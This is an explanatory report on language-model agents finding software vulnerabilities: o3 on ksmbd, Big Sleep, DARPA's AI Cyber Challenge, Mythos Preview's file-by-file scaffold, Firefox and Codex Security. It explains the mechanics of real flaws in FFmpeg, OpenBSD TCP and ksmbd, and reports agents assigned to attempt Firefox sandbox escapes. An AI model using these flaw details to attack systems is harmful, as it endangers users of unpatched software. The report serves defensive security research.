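Heelan ran the test 100 times with o3 on about 3,300 lines of code. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. He also counts 28 false reports, which brings the total to 102, so one of the figures must be slightly off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. The difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance at this sample size.

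Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all of ksmbd's command handlers, and o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Even a rate that low can be useful if runs are cheap. If each run independently has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, 100 runs have about a 63% chance of finding it at least once. But the correct report is hard to recognise, since Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

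Among the reports from this larger test, Heelan found one describing a flaw he hadn't known about. SMB lets two connections share a session. If one connection logs off while the other is handling a request, ksmbd can free the user's record while the second connection is still reading it. The flaw became CVE-2025-37899, and NIST links its entry to patches in the Linux kernel. Heelan doesn't say how many of the 100 runs reported it.

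The report also showed Heelan that his own proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw was insufficient. He had suggested clearing the program's reference to the user record after releasing the record. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because the other connection could use the record after it was released but before the reference was cleared. When Heelan reread o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw, he saw that o3 had made the same mistake in some of them and avoided it in others.

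A reader commented that the discovery was unsurprising because the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was using as a test, and both involve releasing the same user record too early. Heelan replied that he was claiming only that o3 had solved the problem, and that even output that is 99% nonsense is tolerable if something can filter it. In this test, Heelan did the filtering himself, as an expert who had just spent time studying ksmbd, while Big Sleep uses a crash check that doesn't need such an expert.

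### What the prompt supplied

The models probably did not recall these flaws from a published account. The first SQLite flaw was in code that had not reached a release, and the ksmbd flaw was new to a specialist who had been auditing that component. But the researchers supplied some of the information that the models would otherwise have had to remember or work out. Big Sleep received a relevant commit in one case and benefited from evidence from attackers in the other. o3 received the class of flaw to look for and a selection of code containing a flaw closely related to the new one.

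The starting commit helped less in the first SQLite case than the term "variant analysis" suggests. Project Zero describes the new flaw as only loosely related to that commit, which seems to have pointed the agent to a part of SQLite without giving it a pattern to copy. The model's prior knowledge also mattered. It often used generate_series immediately, without looking up which virtual tables existed, and Project Zero says the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than the team did. Such knowledge is available in ordinary code and documentation.

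Running the same agent on the same code without a commit, or with an unrelated one, would show how much the commit contributed. Project Zero reports no such comparison. The published results also don't show what role training on exploit text played. Neither model had to build an attack, since Big Sleep's first SQLite run ended with a crash and o3's run ended with a written description. But both had presumably trained on plenty of text about attacks, which may have helped them recognise the flaws.

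Variant analysis makes it harder to limit a model by leaving material out of its training, because open-source projects publish their patches and a user can add the missing ones to the prompt. Google deliberately supplements a model's training in a similar way. According to TelecomTalk's *Google AI Finds Sandbox Escape Bug in Chrome's Codebase*, a separate agent that Google built for its Chrome browser can consult Chrome's entire change history, which extends its knowledge past the model's training date.

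### Big Sleep's record so far

There appears to be no published total of Big Sleep's findings across all software. In August 2025 Google listed 20 flaws from one large run (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*). A spokesperson said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and an expert reviewed them before Google reported them (Ammon News, *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*). Shah (2026), *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome*, gives a much larger figure, but it covers the work of several AI systems on two releases of the browser.

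Outsiders would struggle to count AI-found flaws from CVE records, because the records rarely name the tool that found a flaw. Cloud providers also often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a record, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

The most precise count covers only V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, from April to September 2026.

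| Reports on V8 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

A vulnerability counted as actionable if it wasn't a duplicate or intended behaviour and developers had made at least one change to fix it. Groß calls the result roughly a tie and doesn't compare costs, because Google has tuned neither system for cost per bug. Even so, Big Sleep has at least caught up with the kind of specialised fuzzer that, in 2024, Project Zero expected to match or beat it.

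On V8, Big Sleep now starts from new commits instead of a past flaw. It reviews them once a day and writes test cases for any bugs it finds. Much of this code must be newer than the model's training data, so recall is an even less likely explanation for its finds than it was for SQLite.

Each system can also find many flaws that the other misses. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped in the six months of reports. Groß thinks this comparison underestimates the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. He recommends that vendors use both systems.

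## Language models combined with fuzzers in the AI Cyber Challenge

Groß's advice to run a fuzzer alongside a language-model agent had already been tested on a large scale. In August 2025, seven systems that combined the two methods competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year DARPA contest for cyber reasoning systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they could count what the systems missed as well as what they found, which nobody can do for Big Sleep.

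In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven systems and the contest's database. Their group includes finalists and organisers, so it had unusual access but isn't neutral.

### The contest

Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted flaws in five projects: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Tika. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. Carney, the contest's manager, says in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the organisers planted 59.

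The systems also found one bug in SQLite that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta's discovery of this bug inspired Project Zero to choose SQLite for Big Sleep. SQLite's developers fixed the bug in the main version of their code, according to a message archived by Openwall (2024).

Seven teams went on to the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Some challenges gave a system 12 hours to search a whole codebase, and others gave it six hours to examine a set of changes to a codebase. In the second kind, the flaw had to appear only after the changes were made, but *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes part of Team Atlanta's system, points out that the faulty code could be outside the changes. For example, a change might switch on an old feature that was already broken.

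A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both lost value with time:

points = weight × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

A proof submitted halfway through a challenge therefore earned 1.5 points, and a patch earned 4.5. Systems could earn smaller amounts for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and could gain or lose points by grouping submissions about the same flaw. The organisers multiplied a system's total for the challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system with *r* = 0.9 lost almost nothing, while one with *r* = 0.4 lost 13%. Without these penalties, the security company Theori would have finished second.

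The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge used small programs written for the contest and supplied only as machine code. The 2025 finalists had the source code of real C and Java projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Teams no longer attacked each other's machines, but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that one team's proof could still defeat another's patch, because the organisers tested patches against proofs from every team.

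The standard of proof was lower than in the 2016 final, because making the program crash or otherwise misbehave was enough. The contest therefore provides evidence about finding and patching flaws, but almost none about writing exploits.

### Which steps the models did

Team Atlanta won with Atlantis, and the security company Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup. Team Atlanta was willing to include any technique that found something its other techniques missed. The team's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), lists symbolic execution, fuzzing directed at chosen places in the code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Trail of Bits used models only where older tools fell short, gave the models small, well-defined tasks, and avoided the most powerful reasoning models. The table is based on the analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

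| Step | Atlantis | Buttercup |
|---|---|---|
| Build the target | Existing build scripts | Existing build scripts |
| Supply starting inputs | Collected inputs and a model | A model |
| Get past code that blocks the fuzzer | A model and symbolic execution | A model |
| Write input generators and grammars | A model | Not used |
| Fuzz | Ordinary fuzzers | Ordinary fuzzers |
| Pick out suspicious code | A model and static analysis | No separate step |
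| Aim an input at a suspected flaw | A model | A model |
| Confirm the crash and remove duplicates | Older tools | Older tools |
| Write the patch | Eight alternative model-based agents | Four agents working in sequence |
| Retest | Proofs, project tests and a model's opinion | Proofs and project tests |

The organisers supplied a harness for every scored challenge. A harness is a small program that passes inputs to a chosen part of the software. For the invented program, it might take a file from the fuzzer and deliver its contents as a message, without needing a network. Choosing which part of the software to test is part of the search for vulnerabilities, so the finalists started with some of the search already done. The organisers did not score the five challenges that had no harness.

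A model produced starting inputs by reading the harness and working out the required input format. Teams usually had the model write a Python script that generated an input, instead of the input itself. This would help if, for example, the invented program accepted only compressed messages. A model would probably make mistakes writing the compressed bytes directly, but it could easily write a script that builds a type 7 message and calls a standard compression library.

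The fuzzers then ran without help from a model. When a fuzzer could not get past a condition in the code, both systems gave a model that code and asked for an input that would satisfy the condition. Mayhem had used symbolic execution for the same job in 2016. Atlantis was the only finalist that also had a symbolic execution engine.

Atlantis also had models write grammars, which describe an input format, and generators, which are programs that produce many different valid inputs. A fuzzer can use these to vary an input's contents without breaking its structure.

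A second group of agents tried to trigger suspected flaws directly. In Atlantis, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another changed that input until it caused a failure. The agents could use a debugger and see which lines of code had run. Both Atlantis and Buttercup passed unsuccessful inputs to the fuzzers, because a small random change might make an input that had almost worked crash the program.

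The systems had trouble confirming crashes and telling flaws apart. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof up to 100 times, but systems that checked only once discarded valid proofs. Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, needed a sanitizer that detects integer overflows, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. In the network program shadowsocks, five planted flaws were on different lines of the same function, and several systems treated them as duplicates.

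Retesting patches was even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the planted flaws and working proofs of them. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by imposing an arbitrary limit, without correcting the condition that should have ended it. Atlantis and Buttercup did better in the contest, where about four in five of their counted patches were accurate.

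### What fuzzing could find alone

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. At the prize ceremony, Carney said that 70 flaws had been planted, so early reports such as CyberScoop's give the shares as 77% found and 61% patched. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%.

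Sources also disagree on the number of challenges. Carney counts 53 challenges in 28 projects, including the five without harnesses. Zhang and colleagues exclude those five and count 48 challenges in 24 projects. The project counts differ by four because four of the excluded challenges used projects that appeared in no other challenge. Trail of Bits (2025) also counts 48 challenges, but in 23 projects.

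To see how much the models had added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same targets. They gave each harness up to six hours on 16 processor cores and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the flaws that the fuzzers found in any of those runs and the additional flaws that at least one contest system found. The last column shows the flaws that neither the fuzzers nor the contest systems found.

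| Language | Planted flaws | Fuzzing alone | Added by the systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

More than half of the planted flaws therefore required no language model. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger so that they could test patching and the removal of duplicates. Fuzzing found much less in Java, partly because the programs expected inputs with a complicated structure, such as XML documents.

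Of the 22 additional flaws, 15 were in challenges that gave the system a set of changes to examine. Such changes narrow the search, as the starting commit did for Big Sleep in SQLite. Two finalists also used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers a fuzzer toward chosen code, but it found no flaws of this kind that the other teams had missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was mainly responsible for the additional discoveries.

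The systems also met conditions that random changes to an input rarely satisfy. Some programs decoded web addresses or unpacked compressed data before reaching the flaw, and others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet. Models could work out these formats from the source code. They failed on two flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that required several steps of encryption or bit manipulation in the right order.

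Nobody reran the contest systems without the models, so the count of 22 is not an exact measure of what the models contributed. But Buttercup and two other finalists consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, shows that systems that use models more don't always find more flaws. It relied on fuzzing and older kinds of program analysis, and used models in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. The team spent only $1,100 on models, yet BugBuster earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Atlantis's 79.6. It finished sixth overall because it lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission code.

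The overall ranking depended more on reliability than on skill at finding flaws. Atlantis finished with 392.8 points and Buttercup with 219.4, but Buttercup stopped making much progress partway through the final, probably because the compiled files for a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

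### What a success cost

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per "competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of a warning or a correct grouping of submissions, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw.

The figure of $152 per success is also hard to reproduce. Carney puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. But Zhang and colleagues' published counts imply only about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. Carney may have counted duplicates, since one finalist alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, but his slides don't show the calculation.

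Trail of Bits published spending by team. Its own system, Buttercup, used $21,100 of model credit and $18,500 of computing to find 28 flaws and patch 19, or about $1,400 per flaw found, including the cost of patching. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, nearly three-quarters of it on computing. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems.

Trail of Bits calls language models "money well-spent" and points out that the top two teams spent the most on them. The pattern holds fairly well across all seven teams, but it is weak evidence that spending more would have earned more points, because a system that breaks down stops both spending on models and scoring.

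### Planted flaws and real ones

The 63 planted flaws were new in the sense that no advisory or patch for them existed. The organisers wrote most of them by hand to prevent models from recalling the answers. However, they based them on flaws found in the past, so a model could have read about something very similar. In one challenge, systems had to find an expression-injection flaw in the logging library Log4j as it stood in July 2013. Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability that caused alarm around the world in 2021, belongs to the same class.

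Planted flaws can also be easier to recognise than natural ones. A few were obvious backdoors containing the word "flag", a convention from hacking competitions. The sets of changes with a planted flaw were small, at 163 to 1,407 lines. The organisers included other sets without planted flaws to see whether systems would find real flaws, and these ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

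The scaffolds also supplied some knowledge of attacks. Atlantis, Buttercup and two other finalists gave their agents written guidance on particular classes of flaw. AEG's hand-written templates had served a similar purpose. The contest can't show how well the models would have done without this guidance, or without training text about similar flaws.

The real flaws are better evidence of what such systems can find in ordinary software, though sources give three different totals. DARPA announced 18 at the ceremony, six in C projects and 12 in Java. The agency was still disclosing them at the time to the developers, who had found and fixed one independently. Zhang and colleagues examined the contest database and counted 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, with every finalist finding at least one.

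The highest total, 27, comes from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which organised the reports to developers. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues from the contest, but that some weren't security flaws. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect errors of any kind when the library reads a document, so an input that merely causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other issues. The total of 27 therefore counts reproducible bugs rather than confirmed zero-days. Neither Woeste nor Zhang and colleagues explain why their totals differ by two.

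Most of the real flaws also look modest. Zhang and colleagues list ten in C, including four integer overflows and only two described as buffer overflows. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space (the area that holds its unfinished function calls). Running out of either doesn't usually give an attacker control of the machine.

The teams have since used their systems on software with no planted flaws. FuzzingBrain's makers, who came fourth in the contest, list 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects and say maintainers have confirmed 43. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, of which developers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight. Team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten zero-days in other programs. These are largely the teams' own counts, but the developers who confirmed vulnerabilities had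 no part in the contest.

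## Searching a codebase with no flaw to start from

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers told each system which parts of a program to test and, in many challenges, which changes to examine. In an open-ended search, the agent gets only a program and a request to find a vulnerability, and nobody knows whether the program contains one that the agent can find. Anthropic searched this way with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and Carlini and colleagues describe the method step by step.

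### One agent for each file

The agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running Mythos Preview. It works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no connection to the internet or other systems. This keeps its experiments from harming anyone and prevents it from looking up published reports. Carlini and colleagues start it with a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

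The agent then reads code until it suspects a mistake, and runs the program to check. In the invented program, it might first suspect that long type 8 messages overflow a buffer. It sends one and nothing happens. It adds a line that prints the length and finds that an earlier routine had already cut the message short. It reads on and notices that type 7 messages never pass through that routine. It sends a long type 7 message, and the sanitizer reports an illegal write. A run ends with either a statement that no bug exists or a report that includes a proof and the steps to reproduce the bug.

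Carlini and colleagues ask each copy of the agent to focus on a different file, because many copies given the same request might report the same bug hundreds of times. They first have Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that interprets raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down, so they may miss a flaw in a low-rated file if the money runs out first.

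Dividing up the code probably also makes each agent more likely to find a flaw in its part, since o3 found the known Linux flaw much less often when Heelan gave it more code to read.

Finally, a new agent receives the bug report and checks whether the bug is real and interesting. This step removes reports that are technically correct but concern, for example, an obscure situation that affects one user in a million.

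Little of Anthropic's setup is specific to security. Project Naptime gave its model four purpose-built tools in 2024, whereas Anthropic used an ordinary programming agent, a sanitizer and a few short requests. Almost all the vulnerabilities came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first request.

### A slice number that also meant "no slice"

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code for H.264, a common format for compressed video. The format divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. While decoding a block, FFmpeg sometimes reads the pixels of the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of the slice number for each block position.

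FFmpeg counts the slices with a 32-bit integer, which can reach the billions, but each table entry is an unsigned 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with −1, a common way to mark entries as empty in C. Because the entries are unsigned, −1 is stored as 65,535, so 65,535 in the table means that no slice owns the position.

In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up a neighbour that doesn't exist and finds the marker.

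| Slice being decoded | Entry for the neighbouring position | FFmpeg's conclusion | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Same slice | Yes |
| 3 | 65,535 (marker) | Not the same slice | Yes |
| 65,535 | 65,535 (marker) | Same slice | No |

In the last case FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside the memory it has reserved.

Ordinary video never gets near this number, since a frame normally has a handful of slices. A full-HD frame has 8,160 blocks, so it would fall far short even if each block had its own slice.

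Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for giving defenders access to the model, reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The same line runs for slice 3 and for slice 65,535, so running it does not necessarily trigger the flaw. A fuzzer that alters an ordinary video file would have to build up tens of thousands of valid slices within one frame, and a file with 1,000 slices reaches no new code that would lead the fuzzer to keep it. Symbolic execution doesn't help much either, because the engine would have to follow the slice-handling code through tens of thousands of repetitions before the dangerous comparison became possible.

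A person reading the code could also easily miss the mistake. The comparison is correct as written, and so is the usual way of filling the table. To see the mistake, a reader has to understand that −1 stands for "no slice", know what it turns into in 16 bits, and notice that nothing limits the slice counter. A model can learn all of that from the program and the rules of C, without any text about attacks. But mismatched integer sizes are also a standard topic in general security text, and we can't tell from this example whether the model relied on that text or on its understanding of the code.

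FFmpeg's developers began using −1 as a marker in 2003, when they added H.264, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar case. Firefox used 16 bits to store a number related to the rows of a web page's table, and a table with more than 65,535 rows could bypass the check meant to keep that number small enough. Fuzzers had also missed this bug for years.

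### Two mistakes in OpenBSD

The OpenBSD flaw combines two mistakes, each of which looks unimportant on its own. It is in the code that handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to make sure all data arrives. A receiver can tell the sender which stretches of data it already has, so that the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps and updates it whenever such a message comes in.

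The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but didn't check its start, which was usually harmless. The other mistake was in the code that updates the list. If one message closed the only gap and also opened a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted. For this to happen, the start of the stretch had to register as both before one point and after a later one. An attacker could meet both conditions because OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them, which gives the wrong answer when they are extremely far apart, and the missing check let the attacker send a position far enough away. OpenBSD then wrote to an invalid address and the whole machine crashed.

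A reviewer who looked at the two mistakes separately could reasonably have dismissed the first as harmless and the second as unreachable. Mythos Preview had to take the first into account while working out whether the second could happen.

### What a thousand runs buy

Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

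If one run finds a flaw with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding the flaw at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.001 and each run costs $20.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 0.1% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

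But one success in 1,000 runs gives an imprecise estimate of *p*. If exactly one run found the OpenBSD flaw, a standard 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The average cost of finding the flaw again could therefore be from less than $4,000 to about $800,000.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance, which isn't true of this scaffold because each agent starts from a different file. The model may also be unable to find some flaws. Suppose half the flaws in a program each have a 0.002 chance of being found in a run, and the rest have no chance. The average is still 0.001, but 1,000 runs would find only about 43% of the flaws, and more runs could never find over 50%.

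However, a search looks for more than one flaw. The OpenBSD runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, the average cost was roughly $500 per finding, though the TCP flaw was the most serious. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities besides the one involving slices.

The case for cheap models uses the same arithmetic. In *Why Mythos Doesn't Matter to Us*, the security company Hacktron imagines a large model that finds a flaw 90% of the time and a small one that finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the price. Four runs of the small model would find the flaw 94% of the time for 40% of the large model's price. The 94% figure holds only if the runs fail independently. If the small model misses a flaw because it doesn't understand the code, it will probably miss it in all four runs.

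### How much the model contributes

The same company often builds both the model and the scaffold, so it's hard to tell which of them led to a finding. The clearest evidence comes from tests that change one and keep the other fixed.

Carlini and colleagues ran three Anthropic models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes by severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest grade and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes across these two grades, roughly twice as many as either of the others, and also did better at the higher grades. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this and attributes the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

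In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe a similar test at Hacktron of eight models from different developers. They ran every model in the company's own scaffold and counted how many of 15 flaws each found in Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback. The fixes had all appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, but not by much. However, Fider is a small application, and Hacktron acknowledges that large models may be necessary for browsers and operating-system kernels.

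### How much the scaffold contributes

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) changed the scaffold, which they call a "harness". In the AI Cyber Challenge, that word refers to a small test program. They searched a real program that forwards requests to language models, and they withhold its name because its flaws were not public at the time. An automatic filter selected about 150 source files, and the agents read the code without running it. Each model then reviewed its own findings, a model from a different family checked the new ones, and further agents tried to prove them.

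Four models worked under different conditions. The minimal prompt asked for vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt told the model to think like an attacker, listed about 27 classes of flaw, described ways around login checks and gave advice on avoiding false alarms. In a third condition, the model also got a map of the code, showing which functions call which and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

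| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a leading closed model | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5, cheaper but strong | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1, mid-range, open-weight | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B, small, open-weight | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

The study's headline result compares the first column with the last, weighted by severity. By this measure, the scaffold improved Gemma by 86% and GPT-5.5 by 2%, with steadily smaller gains for better models. But this comparison combines the effects of the prompt and the map. The middle column suggests that the prompt produced most of the gain. Adding the map to the prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 lost a large part of its gain.

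With the detailed prompt, GLM-5.1 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 did with a minimal one. Some of that improvement may come from GLM-5.1 doing more work, since the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. Gemma stayed far behind the other models with every version of the scaffold. Small differences in the table mean little, because a model's count could shift by a third from one run to the next.

The detailed prompt, like the guidance that finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge gave their agents, supplies security knowledge that a model may lack or fail to use. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* (2026) describes EVOHUNT, a system that leaves the model unchanged and has agents write and revise a "playbook" of instructions, using flaws disclosed from 2023 to 2025 as practice. The playbooks grew to between 1,600 and 2,200 lines.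 In tests on flaws disclosed in 2026, a GPT agent produced six times as many working exploits with one of these playbooks as without it.

An open-weight model with a playbook succeeded on 11.3% of 371 cases, compared with 9.2% for OpenAI's commercial product. The difference is about eight cases, too few to say which system is better. The more important result is that a playbook developed with a stronger model substantially improved weaker ones. Some of a strong model's skill at finding flaws can evidently be written down and given to another model.

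Scaffolds also affect which flaws an agent finds. The identity company Okta searched hundreds of its code repositories with four sequences of steps, using both Mythos and a GPT model for security work. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that different sequences tended to find different types of vulnerability. Models also differ in which flaws they find. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of a model and an agent program, twice each, and found 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 flaws turned up with only one model. Repeating a run also helped, since an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same combination found in two.

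A model's price was a poor predictor of its results. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, found 121 flaws per run at 87 cents each, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 at $1.34 each. The models ran inside different agent programs, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. Most of the flaws were of kinds found in web services, such as ways around policy checks, so the result may not hold for memory errors in FFmpeg or a kernel.

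### Finding a flaw and recognising one

AISLE, a company that builds systems for finding and fixing flaws, goes further, arguing in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models are good enough for much of the detection work and that the value lies in the system around them. AISLE's *System Over Model* adds that a cheap model can examine all of the code, while an expensive one can examine only selected parts. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, likewise pointed to an analysis of a smaller model, which he described as just as good but in need of more scaffolding.

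Whether a model can usefully search a whole codebase depends on how it behaves on code without flaws. A test that shows it only the vulnerable function can't measure that. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a small model recognises nine of the ten. If it also wrongly flags about 5% of the others, it reports about 500 false flaws along with the nine real ones. A scaffold that can test each report by trying to crash the program might still separate them with little effort, but there is often no such test for logic flaws.

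Small models can miss many vulnerabilities even when they are given the right file. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the same four models 21 files from C and C++ projects, each with one known vulnerability. With the detailed prompt, Composer-2.5 found 17, GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found eight and Gemma found four. With the map, each model found one or two more. These vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have identified some of them from memory.

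Finding flaws in difficult software no longer requires a leading closed model. Lbath and colleagues rate an agent as working unattended if it completes the search on a given target without human help and most of its results are valid. They date the first such system to about June 2025. Open-weight models reached the same level in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on one of them, Kimi K2.5.

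### Firefox

Firefox is the best-documented case of a software maker searching its own code on a large scale. Mozilla had previously used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read high-risk code, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved once the agents could write and run test cases. Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs in February 2026. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing systems.

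Mozilla began by having agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for a difficult kind of flaw, a way out of Firefox's sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted process that runs website content and should contain the damage if an attacker takes it over. The agents could rewrite the code inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who already controlled it, but not the code outside. Mozilla's engineers watched the first runs and adjusted the instructions, then ran many agents in parallel, each on a separate virtual machine with its own file to search.

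Mozilla's search was less open-ended than Anthropic's, because its staff chose the files and functions with the help of automatic signals. In the core of the request, Mozilla told the agent that a particular piece of code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. Switching to Mythos Preview took little new work, and Mozilla says it improved the search, the test cases and the explanations.

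In 2025 Mozilla had fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month. In April 2026 it fixed 423.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Other internal work | 111 |

Mozilla attributes roughly a third of the last group to Mythos Preview, a third to other models using the same scaffold, and a third to other methods such as fuzzing. This brings Mythos Preview's total to about 300 of the 423. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own improved techniques, but it hasn't published how much each contributed. Effort also increased, with more than 100 people contributing code to the fixes.

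Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It assigns the high rating according to the type of memory error, usually without checking whether an exploit is possible, so even a bug rated high may not let an attacker take over a computer.

Logs of failed runs show that agents repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Human researchers had reported several such escapes in recent years, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. This change stopped all the attempts that Mozilla describes. The model may have learned the approach from accounts of earlier attacks or worked it out from the code, but the logs don't show which.

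### From commits to the Linux kernel

OpenAI began with Aardvark, a tool for monitoring other people's projects. *Introducing Aardvark* (October 2025) describes it as an agent that finds flaws by reading code and running tests, without relying on fuzzing. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026.

Anthropic's scaffold starts by rating files, whereas Codex Security starts by writing a threat model, which describes what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The project's developers can correct this description. For the invented program, it might include the fact that strangers can send messages and the rule that only a record's owner may delete the record. The agent can then check the type 9 code against that rule, which a fuzzer or a symbolic engine doesn't have. Codex Security then searches the project's history and each new commit, tries to trigger suspected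 flaws in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch.

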